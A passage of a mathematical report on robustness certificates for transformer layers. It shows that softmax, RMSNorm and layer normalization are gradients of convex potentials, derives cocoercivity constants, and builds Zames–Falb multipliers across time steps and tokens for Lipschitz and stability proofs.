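$$(\Delta x_i-\Delta x_j)^2+2\,\Delta p_i\,\Delta p_j\ge 0 .$$

This incremental constraint couples individual pairs of softmax coordinates and gives each pair its own nonnegative weight. The reduction of $T$ to $\lambda I+s\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ applies only to constraints of the form $\Delta p^\top T(\Delta x-\Delta p)\ge 0$, so it does not contradict this one.

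## Proofs from convex potentials: one weight per layer

The counterexamples leave $T=\lambda I$ as the candidate that all three layers share, but they don't show that it is valid. The proof relies on a property that has nothing to do with coordinates. Each of the three layers is a *gradient map*, a vector-valued function that is the gradient of a scalar function, its *potential*. If the potential is convex and its gradient $w(x)$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then any two inputs satisfy

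$$\Delta w^\top(L\,\Delta x-\Delta w)\ge 0 .$$

Optimization theorists call this inequality *cocoercivity*. It implies the Lipschitz bound, since $\|\Delta w\|^2\le L\,\Delta w^\top\Delta x\le L\|\Delta w\|\|\Delta x\|$, and it also restricts the direction the output can move. Multiplying it by any $\lambda\ge 0$ gives the scalar multiplier.

### Why the inequality holds

The general statement is the Baillon–Haddad theorem of 1977. Bauschke and Combettes (2009), in *The Baillon-Haddad Theorem Revisited*, give two short proofs, one of them for potentials with continuous second derivatives. The potentials of softmax and the normalizations have such derivatives, so a similar argument is enough here. Average the Hessian of the potential along the segment between the two inputs and call the result $H$. Then $\Delta w=H\,\Delta x$. Every Hessian on the segment is symmetric with eigenvalues between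 0 and $L$, so $H$ is too. Let $h_k$ be its eigenvalues and $d_k$ the components of $\Delta x$ along its eigenvectors. Then

$$\Delta w^\top(L\,\Delta x-\Delta w)=\sum_k h_k(L-h_k)\,d_k^2\ge 0 .$$

This applies the scalar argument $s(1-s)\ge 0$ along the eigenvectors of $H$ instead of the coordinate axes. For an elementwise layer, the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes for every pair of inputs, so the solver can weight each term separately. For softmax and the normalizations, the eigenvectors change from pair to pair, so the solver has no fixed directions to weight.

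The proof needs both convexity and symmetry. Bauschke and Combettes point out that $w(x)=-x$ has Lipschitz constant 1 but violates the inequality; its potential is concave. The quarter turn $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(-x_2,x_1)$ also has Lipschitz constant 1, but it violates the inequality because $\Delta w^\top\Delta x$ is always zero. Its Jacobian isn't symmetric, so it has no potential.

Heath and Wills (2005), in *Zames-Falb multipliers for quadratic programming*, studied functions of this kind in controllers that solve a small optimization problem at every time step, where each output can depend on every input. They proved the inequality with $L=1$ and showed that the solution map is the gradient of a convex potential. They needed the potential because multipliers across time require more than this single inequality.

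Cocoercivity is an incremental constraint, so it serves both Lipschitz proofs and stability proofs, even about an equilibrium whose coordinates differ.

### The three potentials

The potential of softmax is the log-sum-exp function,

$$f(x)=\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{x_i},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}=p_i .$$

*Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) obtains softmax from it in the same way, for a network that stores and retrieves patterns. The Hessian of $f$ is the softmax Jacobian $J$, and $u^\top Ju$ is a variance, so $f$ is convex.

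The constant $L=\tfrac12$ follows in two more steps. The variance of numbers in an interval of length $R$ is at most $R^2/4$. Here $R=u_i-u_j$, where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the largest and smallest entries of $u$, so $R^2\le 2(u_i^2+u_j^2)\le 2\|u\|^2$. Therefore $u^\top Ju\le R^2/4\le\tfrac12\|u\|^2$.

*Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* (2018) had only the weaker constant $L=1$. It identifies softmax as a proximity operator, and all such operators satisfy the inequality with that constant. Nair measured how close trained models come to the sharper value $\tfrac12$. With small random changes to real attention scores, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B, so a smaller global constant would be wrong for attention in practice as well as in theory. Nair also mentions a published claim of $\tfrac14$. That is the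 largest possible entry of $J$, but the norm of $J$ can be twice as large.

For RMSNorm without its gain, take

$$f(x)=n\sqrt{\|x\|^2/n+\varepsilon}.$$

With $r=\sqrt{\|x\|^2/n+\varepsilon}$, the gradient of the potential $nr$ is $n\cdot\frac{1}{2r}\cdot\frac{2x}{n}=x/r$, which is the layer. The potential is convex because it equals $\sqrt n$ times the length of $x$ with the constant entry $\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$ appended. Its Hessian has eigenvalues $1/r$ and $\varepsilon/r^3$, as found earlier. Since $r\ge\sqrt\varepsilon$, neither exceeds $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, and both equal it at the origin. So $L=1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, and no smaller constant works for all inputs.

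Layer normalization has the same potential, evaluated at the centred input: $f(x)=n\sqrt{\|Px\|^2/n+\varepsilon}$. Its gradient is $P(Px)/r=Px/r$, because centring a vector twice is the same as centring it once. Centring can't lengthen a vector, so $L=1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ remains valid. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses this potential to design a transformer block that lowers an energy function when applied repeatedly.

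$L$ depends on where $\varepsilon$ is added in the formula. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) adds $\varepsilon$ to the sum of squares instead of the mean, and the constant becomes $\sqrt n/\sqrt\varepsilon$. At width 768 and the same $\varepsilon$, that is about 28 times larger.

### A smaller constant away from the worst inputs

The slope is near $1/\sqrt\varepsilon\approx 316$ only for inputs close to zero. For a token whose root mean square is near 1, the slope is near 1, so a bound that covers all inputs can be hundreds of times too large for the tokens that occur in practice.

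*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) considers getting a finite constant either by assuming that inputs stay away from zero or by relying on $\varepsilon$. The first way also works for cocoercivity, by an argument worked out here. If every input has root mean square at least $\rho$, we can replace RMSNorm on all smaller inputs by the linear map $x/\sqrt{\rho^2+\varepsilon}$. The new function is continuous, is still the gradient of a convex potential, and has slope at most $1/\sqrt{\rho^2+\varepsilon}$ everywhere. By the Baillon–Haddad theorem, it satisfies the cocoercivity inequality with that constant. RMSNorm does too on every input that can occur, because the two functions agree there. For $\rho=\tfrac12$ the constant falls from 316 to 2. The same argument works for layer normalization, with $\rho$ measured after centring.

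Wachsmuth and Wachsmuth (2022), in *A simple proof of the Baillon–Haddad theorem on open subsets*, prove that the theorem holds on any open convex set, with the Lipschitz constant for that set alone. For softmax, the score vectors with $p_1>0.9$ form such a set, because $-\log p_1=f(x)-x_1$ is convex. Nair's proof bounds the norm of $J$ by the largest value of $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is below 0.18 on this set. The analyst can therefore use $L=0.18$ when the same token keeps more than 0.9 of the attention weight.

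Such constants are valid only if the inputs provably stay in the region. For elementwise layers, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) guarantee this in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* by computing a box that contains every input each layer can receive. They then give each neuron its own slope interval and weight. For a softmax or normalization layer, the box can lower $L$, but the layer still gets only one weight.

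### Moving gains and biases into the next layer

The potentials above leave out the learned gain $g$ and bias $b$. The bias doesn't matter, because it cancels in differences and adding $b^\top x$ to the potential would produce it anyway. The gain does matter, because a gradient map must have a symmetric Jacobian, since second derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation. If $J$ is the Jacobian of RMSNorm without the gain, the Jacobian with it is $\mathrm{diag}(g)J$, as *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) also writes it. Because $J$ is symmetric, the $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ entries of this product are $g_iJ_{ij}$ and $g_jJ_{ij}$, which are equal only if $g_i=g_j$ or $J_{ij}=0$. The layer is therefore not a gradient map unless all gains are equal.

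A small example shows that the inequality then really fails. Take RMSNorm with gains $(1,3)$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, and move the input from $(10,10)$ to $(12,11)$. Without the gains, the output changes by about $(0.042,\,-0.044)$. With them,

$$\Delta x=(2,1),\qquad \Delta w\approx(0.042,\,-0.133),\qquad \Delta w^\top\Delta x\approx-0.048 .$$

The inequality requires $L\,\Delta w^\top\Delta x\ge\|\Delta w\|^2$, so no positive $L$ satisfies it when the inner product is negative. The inner product would be positive if the gains were equal and positive.

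Hoover and colleagues avoid the problem by giving layer normalization a single scalar gain, together with a bias for each coordinate. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) does the same. Ordinary transformers learn one gain per coordinate, so an analyst who wants to certify an existing network can't make that choice. The gain has to move into the next linear map. If the next layer applies a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $c$, then

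$$W(g\odot y+b)+c=(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g))\,y+(Wb+c),$$

where $y$ is the normalized vector. The network computes exactly the same function. If several matrices read the same normalized token, as the query, key and value matrices of attention do, each of them absorbs the gain. Negative and zero gains cause no trouble either, since they are now just entries of a known matrix.

Folding the gain into the next matrix also keeps information that a norm bound would lose. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* bounds the Lipschitz constant of layer normalization, including its gain, by $\max_i|g_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Suppose $g=(0.1,\,1)$ and the next matrix is $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.1)$. The largest gain times the norm of $W$ is 1, but the combined matrix $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ has norm 0.1.

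Softmax has no gain, but the same symmetry test shows which operations can be included in the nonlinearity. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) applies the test to softmax together with the matrices before and after it. The combination is a gradient map only if those matrices satisfy a symmetry condition, which trained attention weights need not satisfy. Hoover and colleagues had to add a second term to ordinary attention to get a block with an energy function. For a certificate, the analyst can leave the weights unchanged and treat only the softmax as the nonlinearity. Any factor that multiplies the scores, such as the usual division by the square root of the key dimension, also belongs with the weights.

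### What one weight buys

The one-input softmax network from the counterexamples has true Lipschitz constant $\tfrac14$. Its mirror image uses scores $(t,0)$ and the second softmax output, so $W_1=(1,0)^\top$ and $W_2=(0,1)$. Both matrices have norm 1 and softmax has Lipschitz constant $\tfrac12$, so multiplying these gives the bound $1\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac12$.

Now use the inequality with $L=\tfrac12$ and one weight $\lambda$, and write $L_{\text{net}}$ for the bound on the whole network. The LMI for one hidden layer keeps its form, except that the off-diagonal blocks gain a factor $L$. In this example it becomes

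$$\begin{bmatrix}-L_{\text{net}}^2&\lambda/2&0\\ \lambda/2&-2\lambda&0\\ 0&0&1-2\lambda\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0 .$$

The last entry requires $\lambda\ge\tfrac12$. The upper left block requires $2\lambda L_{\text{net}}^2\ge\lambda^2/4$, which simplifies to $L_{\text{net}}^2\ge\lambda/8$. The best choice is therefore $\lambda=\tfrac12$, which gives $L_{\text{net}}=\tfrac14$. This is the exact constant and half the product of norms.

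Completing the square shows where the factor of two comes from:

$$\Delta w^\top(L\,\Delta x-\Delta w)\ge 0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Bigl\|\Delta w-\frac L2\,\Delta x\Bigr\|\le\frac L2\,\|\Delta x\| .$$

The output change lies in a ball centred at $\tfrac L2\Delta x$ whose surface passes through the origin. A Lipschitz bound alone allows a ball of twice the radius, centred at the origin. In the example, $\Delta x$ points along the first coordinate, so the second output can change by up to $\tfrac12|\Delta t|$ in the larger ball but only $\tfrac14|\Delta t|$ in the smaller one.

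Put another way, the layer is $\tfrac L2$ times the sum of the identity and a map $N$ that never increases distances:

$$w(x)=\frac L2\,\bigl(x+N(x)\bigr).$$

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, build their bounds on splits of this kind. For one hidden layer, the identity part contributes the matrix product $W_2W_1$ and $N$ contributes the product of norms, so

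$$L_{\text{net}}\le\frac L2\bigl(\|W_2W_1\|+\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\bigr).$$

In the example $W_2W_1=0$, because no direct path leads from the first score to the second output. The identity part disappears and $\tfrac14$ remains.

The LMI is never worse than this formula and is sometimes better. By the S-lemma, the S-procedure is exact for a single quadratic constraint, so the LMI finds the exact worst case among all changes that satisfy the inequality. The formula can be worse because it adds two worst cases that may occur at different inputs. For the two-unit ReLU example with $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,2)$, the formula gives 2.5 and the LMI with one weight gives $\tfrac{17}{8}=2.125$.

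For one hidden layer, a single weight can't improve on the product of norms by more than a factor of two. If $\Delta x$ is in the direction that $W_1$ stretches most, the inequality allows $N$ to turn $W_1\Delta x$ in any direction, including the one that $W_2$ stretches most, and with either sign. At least one sign doesn't cancel the identity part, so the bound is at least $\tfrac L2\|W_2\|\|W_1\|$. The softmax example reaches this limit.

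Deeper networks offer more room. For three weight matrices with two layers of constant 1 between them, the formula of Combettes and Pesquet averages four terms:

$$\tfrac14\bigl(\|W_3W_2W_1\|+\|W_3W_2\|\|W_1\|+\|W_3\|\|W_2W_1\|+\|W_3\|\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\bigr).$$

The last term alone is a quarter of the product of norms. Each further layer doubles the number of terms but adds only one weight to LipSDP.

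### What one weight gives up

With a diagonal multiplier, the solver can give each coordinate a weight that reflects how much the next layer uses it, but $T=\lambda I$ forces all coordinates in a layer to share one weight. Combettes and Pesquet's experiment on 1,000 random three-layer ReLU networks gives a rough idea of how much this loosens the bound. Their formula averaged 0.67 of the product of norms, and a second bound that uses the elementwise structure of ReLU averaged 0.45.

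For ReLU the loss has no upper limit. If we replace the entries 2 and $\tfrac12$ in the two-unit example by $a$ and $1/a$, the true constant is still 1 and the diagonal multiplier still gives it, but the bound with one weight is $(a^2+a^{-2})/2$.

By contrast, separate weights would not improve the bound for softmax between the same matrices. The softmax Jacobian is $p_1p_2\,dd^\top$ with $d=(1,-1)$, so the true constant is $\tfrac14\|W_2d\|\|W_1d\|=(a^2+a^{-2})/4$. The bound with one weight is half of the ReLU value, because $L=\tfrac12$, and it equals the true constant for every $a$. It cannot be smaller because softmax passes a change in the strongly amplified first score to the strongly amplified second output.

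RMSNorm lies in between. For $a=2$ the bound with one weight is $2.125/\sqrt\varepsilon$, about twice the true constant of about $1.016/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which comes from maximizing the norm of $W_2JW_1$ over all inputs. As $a$ grows, the ratio rises to about 2.6. Near the origin RMSNorm is almost a plain division by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which acts on each coordinate separately and would allow separate weights. Large inputs mix the coordinates and make separate weights invalid, and a global constraint has to hold for both kinds of input. Since $\lambda I$ is the only symmetric $T$ that is valid for all pairs of RMSNorm inputs, the solver can't close this gap by choosing a better $T$.

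A single weight doesn't save much computation in return. For a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units, Fazlyab and colleagues' method took 473 seconds with one weight and 735 seconds with one weight per neuron.

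## Proofs across time and tokens: Zames–Falb multipliers for gradient maps

The solver cannot weight the coordinates of softmax or the normalization layers separately, but a network usually applies the same layer many times, at every time step in a recurrent loop or to every token in a transformer. The analyst can then compare the whole output vector from one application with the whole input vector from another. Zames–Falb multipliers use such comparisons and remain valid for these layers because each is a gradient map.

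Zames and Falb proved their result for scalar functions and, according to Heath and Wills, remarked that it would generalize "easily" to vector-valued ones. Safonov and Kulkarni (2000), in *Zames-Falb multipliers for MIMO nonlinearities*, showed that the generalization needs a further restriction. Suppose $\varphi$ is monotone ($\Delta w^\top\Delta v\ge 0$ for any two inputs), with $\varphi(0)=0$ and $\|\varphi(v)\|\le c\|v\|$. As Heath and Wills state the theorem, $\varphi$ then admits Zames–Falb multipliers exactly when it is a gradient map.

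### From convexity to a filter

Let $f$ be the convex potential of $\varphi$, with $f(0)=0$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so any two inputs $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$f(b)-f(a)\le \varphi(b)^\top(b-a).$$

Take a signal $v(k)$ of finite energy with outputs $w(k)=\varphi(v(k))$. Set $b=v(k)$ and $a=v(k-j)$, and sum over all $k$. A delay doesn't change the sum of $f(v(k))$ over all time, so the left side adds up to zero:

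$$\sum_k w(k)^\top v(k)\ \ge\ \sum_k w(k)^\top v(k-j).$$

If $\varphi$ is odd, then $f$ is even, and setting $a=-v(k-j)$ gives the same inequality with a minus sign on the right. Odd maps therefore allow lag weights of either sign.

The version for a map with Lipschitz constant $L$ also has to use the slope limit. Heath and Wills change variables, so that $\beta v-w$ becomes the input of a new gradient map, and apply the result above to that map. Their argument needs $\beta$ to be slightly larger than the slope limit. A direct derivation, worked out here, avoids this margin. It starts from a sharper tangent inequality:

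$$f(b)-f(a)\le \varphi(b)^\top(b-a)-\frac1{2L}\|\varphi(b)-\varphi(a)\|^2 .$$

To prove it, we subtract the linear function $\varphi(b)^\top x$ from $f(x)$. The result is convex and has its minimum at $b$. One gradient step from $a$ with step size $1/L$ lowers it by at least the last term, so its value at $a$ exceeds the minimum by at least that much.

Now sum over time as before. The squared differences add up to $2\sum_k\|w(k)\|^2-2\sum_k w(k)^\top w(k-j)$, which gives

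$$\sum_k w(k)^\top\Bigl\{\bigl[Lv(k)-w(k)\bigr]-\bigl[Lv(k-j)-w(k-j)\bigr]\Bigr\}\ge 0 .$$

Adding these inequalities over many lags, together with the cocoercivity inequality relative to the origin, gives the full multiplier:

$$\sum_k w(k)^\top\sum_j m_j\bigl[Lv(k-j)-w(k-j)\bigr]\ge 0,\qquad m_j\le 0\ \text{ for } j\ne 0,\qquad \sum_j m_j\ge 0 .$$

The weights must satisfy the same conditions as in the scalar case, except that their sum may be zero. For odd maps, the magnitudes of the weights at nonzero lags must add up to at most $m_0$.

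### Monotone maps without a potential

Rotating the plane by 60 degrees is a monotone map, since $w^\top v=\tfrac12\|v\|^2$. But its matrix isn't symmetric, so it has no potential. Feed it a signal that itself rotates by 60 degrees per step: three unit vectors at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and zero at all other times. Each output equals the next input for as long as the signal continues, so

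$$\sum_k w(k)^\top v(k)=1.5,\qquad \sum_k w(k)^\top v(k+1)=2 .$$

The inequality for lag $-1$ requires the first sum to be at least as large as the second, so it fails.

The same idea proves that the potential is necessary in general. Choose any list of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_p$ and run through it many times, so that the ends of the signal hardly matter. The inequality for lag $-1$ then requires

$$\sum_{i=1}^p \varphi(x_i)^\top(x_i-x_{i+1})\ge 0,\qquad x_{p+1}=x_1 .$$

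This property is called *cyclic monotonicity*. *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems* (Kharitenko and Scherer, 2022) uses it to define slope restriction for vector-valued maps. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, a continuous map on the whole space satisfies it for every list only if the map is the gradient of a convex function.

Safonov and Kulkarni also found that the potential is unnecessary if the filter is a real-valued function of frequency, which means that lags $j$ and $-j$ have equal weights. Monotonicity applied to $v(k)$ and $v(k-j)$ and summed over $k$ gives

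$$2\sum_k w(k)^\top v(k)\ \ge\ \sum_k w(k)^\top\bigl[v(k-j)+v(k+j)\bigr].$$

For a long rotating signal, the average product is $\tfrac12$ without a delay, 1 with the next input and $-\tfrac12$ with the previous one. The last two average to $\tfrac14$, which is less than $\tfrac12$, so the symmetric comparison holds.

This exception doesn't help when a normalization layer's unequal gains stay inside it, because the layer need not be monotone. For RMSNorm with gains $(1,3)$, a signal that alternates for long enough between $(10,10)$ and $(12,11)$ violates the symmetric inequality for $j=1$.

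### One filter for all coordinates

In the theorem, each $m_j$ is a number that multiplies a whole vector, so the filter is a scalar filter times the identity matrix. A two-step signal for RMSNorm shows that a lagged comparison of one coordinate fails. Let $v(1)=(2,100)$ and $v(2)=(1,0)$, with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. The first output coordinates are about $0.028$ and $1.414$, because the large second entry shrinks the first output at time 1. Using only the first coordinate,

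$$\sum_k w_1(k)v_1(k)\approx 1.47,\qquad \sum_k w_1(k)v_1(k-1)\approx 2.83 ,$$

so the delayed input correlates more strongly with the output than the current one does. The comparison of whole vectors still holds, because the second coordinate contributes about 141 to the undelayed sum.

A single filter can still be much better than a single weight. Consider the linear system

$$v(k)=-1.8\,v(k-1)-0.9\,v(k-2)+1.1\,w(k-1)+0.6\,w(k-2),\qquad w(k)=\varphi(v(k)).$$

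Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, computed the largest slope of a scalar $\varphi$ for which multipliers over a window of $N$ time steps prove stability. The value for one step, calculated for this report, is $1/4.55$, or about 0.22, where 4.55 is the largest real part of the system's frequency response.

| Time steps in the window | Largest certified slope |
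|---:|---:|
| 1 (constant multiplier) | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 1.83 |

These numbers also apply to layers that mix coordinates because, as Kharitenko and Scherer point out, the Zames–Falb test gives the same result for one scalar loop as for $d$ copies of the linear system joined by a gradient map on $d$ coordinates. For example, suppose every softmax score follows the recursion above and $w$ is $c$ times the deviation of the softmax weights from their equilibrium. Softmax has Lipschitz constant $\tfrac12$, so the slope limit is $c/2$. The constant multiplier proves stability up to $c\approx0.44$, and the six-step window up to $c\approx3.66$.

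For scalar functions, *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* notes that the conditions on the weights are both necessary and sufficient for preserving positivity. Joaquin Carrasco conjectured that the stability test is also exact, meaning that any loop without a suitable multiplier is unstable for some permitted $\varphi$. Kharitenko disproved this with the same linear system. For that system, Zames–Falb multipliers of any length prove stability only up to a slope of about 1.84, but a full-block multiplier proves it up to 2.1466. Instability is known from 2.1471 onwards.

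That extra range is not available for gradient maps in general. Kharitenko and Scherer proved that if no Zames–Falb multiplier exists, then for some number of coordinates there are gradient maps that make the gain of the copied system arbitrarily large. For this system, they can construct a gradient map on five coordinates that gives the loop infinite gain, for any slope limit above 1.86. At a slope limit of 2, the loop is therefore stable with every scalar function but not with every gradient map. Certifying softmax or RMSNorm beyond 1.86 in such a loop requires some property of the layer other than its potential and its Lipschitz constant.

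### Tokens that share a layer

The proof of the lag inequality used time only to cancel the potentials. Tokens can serve the same purpose. Let $m$ tokens $v_1,\dots,v_m$ pass through the same map, with outputs $w_i=\varphi(v_i)$, and let $\pi$ be any permutation of the tokens. Apply the sharper tangent inequality with $b=v_i$ and $a=v_{\pi(i)}$, and add over $i$. Every potential appears once with each sign, so

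$$\sum_{i=1}^m w_i^\top\Bigl\{\bigl[Lv_i-w_i\bigr]-\bigl[Lv_{\pi(i)}-w_{\pi(i)}\bigr]\Bigr\}\ge 0 .$$

If we stack the tokens into long vectors $v$ and $w$ and let $P$ be the permutation matrix of $\pi$, the inequality becomes $w^\top\bigl((I-P)\otimes I_n\bigr)(Lv-w)\ge 0$. Here the Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the $m\times m$ matrix $I-P$ with that entry times the $n\times n$ identity $I_n$.

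Weighted sums of these matrices give the whole class of doubly hyperdominant matrices. Suppose that $H$ is one whose rows and columns all sum to zero, and let $d$ be its largest diagonal entry. Then $I-H/d$ has nonnegative entries, and its rows and columns sum to one. By Birkhoff's theorem, it is a weighted average of permutation matrices $P_k$ with weights $\beta_k$, so

$$H=d\sum_k\beta_k(I-P_k).$$

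If some rows or columns have a positive sum, add a fictitious token with $v=0$ and $w=0$, and give $H$ an extra row and column that bring all sums to zero. Su, Seiler and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers*, use the same extension for scalar sequences. The fictitious token is a true input-output pair because $\varphi(0)=0$, and it adds nothing to the quadratic form. Every doubly hyperdominant $H$ therefore gives a valid constraint:

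$$w^\top(H\otimes I_n)(Lv-w)\ge 0 .$$

A small example shows what coupling the tokens can add. Two tokens pass through RMSNorm, and the network feeds the outputs back as

$$Lv_1=1.1\,w_1-2\,w_2,\qquad Lv_2=w_1 .$$

The aim is to prove that the origin is the only equilibrium. With separate weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the tokens, the quadratic form is

$$\lambda_1w_1^\top(0.1\,w_1-2\,w_2)+\lambda_2w_2^\top(w_1-w_2).$$

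At $w_2=0$ the form equals $0.1\lambda_1\|w_1\|^2$, which is never negative, so no choice of weights works. With $H=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$, the mixed terms cancel and the form equals $-0.9\|w_1\|^2-\|w_2\|^2$. The constraint requires this to be nonnegative, so both outputs must be zero.

Comparisons across time and across tokens can also be combined, since the proof only requires $\varphi$ to be the same for every token at every time step. The filter then has one $m\times m$ matrix $H_j$ per lag. These matrices satisfy the same conditions as the lag matrices that Vahedi Noori and colleagues use for ReLU, but they couple tokens instead of coordinates.

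Heath and Wills credit D'Amato, Rotea, Megretski and Jönsson (2001) with a more general class of multipliers for repeated nonlinearities. Kulkarni and Safonov (2002), in *All multipliers for repeated monotone nonlinearities*, derived the largest class of time-invariant linear filters that preserve positivity for repeated monotone nonlinearities. *Stability multipliers for MIMO monotone nonlinearities* (2003) did the same for nonlinearities made up of vector-valued blocks. Mancera and Safonov (2005) treated repeated vector-valued maps in *All stability multipliers for repeated MIMO nonlinearities*. Kharitenko credits Mancera and Safonov with proving that, for a repeated scalar function, the doubly hyperdominant matrices are the largest class for constraints of the form $w^\top Mv\ge0$. For elementwise layers, Fetzer (2017), in *From classical absolute stability tests towards a comprehensive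 robustness analysis*, parametrizes full-block Zames–Falb multipliers, which can mix coordinates as well as times.

### Checking the hypotheses for each layer

With the gain and bias moved into the next matrix, RMSNorm and layer normalization map zero to zero and have the convex potentials found earlier. They are also odd, meaning that changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output. They therefore meet every condition at the origin, and lag weights of either sign are valid, with $L=1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

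Softmax doesn't vanish at zero, so we have to apply the multiplier to the shifted map $u\mapsto\mathrm{softmax}(x^\ast+u)-p^\ast$, where $x^\ast$ is an equilibrium with output $p^\ast$. The potential of this map is the log-sum-exp function at $x^\ast+u$ minus the linear term $p^{\ast\top}u$. It is still convex, and $L$ is still $\tfrac12$. But the shifted map is odd only when there are two scores and they are tied at equilibrium. With three tied scores, raising one far enough increases its weight by almost $\tfrac23$, but lowering it can reduce the weight by at most $\tfrac13$.

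Using signed weights would give a false constraint. For three scores with equilibrium zero and successive deviations $(-100,0,0)$ and $(10,0,0)$, the undelayed sum $\sum_k w(k)^\top v(k)$ is about 40. But the comparison with a sign-reversed, delayed input requires this sum to be at least $-\sum_k w(k)^\top v(k-1)$, which is about 66.7.

For normalization layers, $h$ also can't take negative values at any equilibrium where the normalized vector isn't zero, because the shifted map is no longer odd. Nonnegative $h$, that is, $m_j\le0$ at nonzero lags, is still allowed for both softmax and the normalizations. For a constant equilibrium, the shifted map is the same at every time step, so comparisons across time remain valid.

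Comparisons across tokens need more care, because different tokens usually have different equilibria. Suppose that two tokens pass through RMSNorm of width 2, one with equilibrium $(1,1)$ and the other with equilibrium $(10,10)$. Move both by $(1,0)$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the outputs change by about

$$(0.265,\,-0.368)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.046,\,-0.049).$$

For $H=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}$, the input deviations cancel but the output deviations don't, and the quadratic form is about $-0.149$. The shifted layers are two different functions, so they no longer form a repeated block. The solver may couple only tokens that share an equilibrium, and each of the other tokens can only have its own weight or filter.

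The same numbers show that this coupling is invalid in Lipschitz bounds, where the reference is a second set of token values instead of an equilibrium. Those values need not be equal across tokens, so the off-diagonal entries of $H$ must be zero. Each token still keeps its own weight $\lambda_i$, because cocoercivity holds for each token separately.

### Future inputs and terminal costs

The lag inequality holds for sums over all time. The energy argument for stability proceeds step by step, so it requires an inequality that holds for sums up to every time $K$. The lag inequality meets this requirement when it compares each input with a past one. If the signal starts at $k=1$, the potentials that don't cancel are those of the last $j$ inputs, and these are nonnegative because $f$ has its minimum at the origin.

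Comparisons with future inputs can fail when the sum stops early. For the next input,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}w(k)^\top\bigl[v(k)-v(k+1)\bigr]\ \ge\ f(v(1))-f(v(K))\ \ge\ -f(v(K)).$$

The tangent inequality with $a=0$ gives $f(v(K))\le w(K)^\top v(K)$. Adding the quadratic term $w(K)^\top v(K)$ therefore makes the total nonnegative at every $K$. A term like this, which depends only on the signals the filter stores at the last step, is called a *terminal cost*.

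*Dissipativity, Convexity and Tight O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers for Safety Guarantees* (Scherer, 2022) gives a convex parametrization of constraints with a terminal cost for general Zames–Falb multipliers, so the solver can search for the filter and the terminal cost together. The result covers subdifferentials of convex functions, which extend the gradient to functions with kinks, so it applies to all three layers. Scherer also sketches how to use it to analyze optimization algorithms and neural network controllers. Storing past signals adds filter states, which make the LMI larger.

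### Finite gain without incremental gain

A stability proof with these multipliers bounds the size of a loop's response to an outside input. It doesn't in general bound how much the response changes when the input changes, which is measured by the *incremental gain*, the Lipschitz constant of the whole loop. Miller (2025) warns in *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems* that Zames–Falb-type multipliers may give invalid certificates in the incremental setting.

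The failure has the same cause as for tokens with different equilibria. If $v'(k)$ is the reference trajectory, the difference $\Delta v(k)$ passes through the map $\varphi(v'(k)+\cdot)-\varphi(v'(k))$, which changes as the reference moves. Comparing values at two times then means comparing two different maps. A constant multiplier avoids the problem because it combines only values from the same time.

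Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025) show what the multipliers guarantee in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*. They treat scalar nonlinearities in detail and state that the results generalize to vector-valued ones with a convex potential. For noise, the guarantee is a bound on average power, the long-run mean of the squared signal. If a loop has gain at most $\gamma$ for finite-energy inputs, then the root mean square of its output is at most $\gamma$ times that of its input. The proof cuts the input off at time $T$, applies the gain bound to the part before $T$, divides by $T$ and lets $T$ grow. A small persistent noise therefore causes only a small persistent response when the other inputs die out.

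Constant inputs move the equilibrium. The same gain bound holds around the new steady state if the multiplier doesn't rely on oddness, because the shifted function is still monotone and doesn't change with time. This argument fails for multipliers that need oddness, since the shifted function may not be odd. That makes little difference for softmax, where the analyst could rarely use oddness anyway. For a normalization layer, the analyst has to give up signed weights if the bound must hold around every constant input.

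A periodic input restricts which lags a multiplier can use. Around a response with period $T$, the shifted function also has period $T$, so it is the same function only at times that differ by a multiple of $T$. Dmitry Altshuller proposed multipliers that use only these lags. Heath and colleagues prove that, among Zames–Falb multipliers that don't rely on oddness, only these preserve positivity for every monotone nonlinearity with period $T$. If a response with period $T$ exists and there is a suitable multiplier of Altshuller's type, that response is unique and attracts all other trajectories. Heath and colleagues also prove that such a response exists when the linear part is finite-dimensional and the input meets mild conditions.

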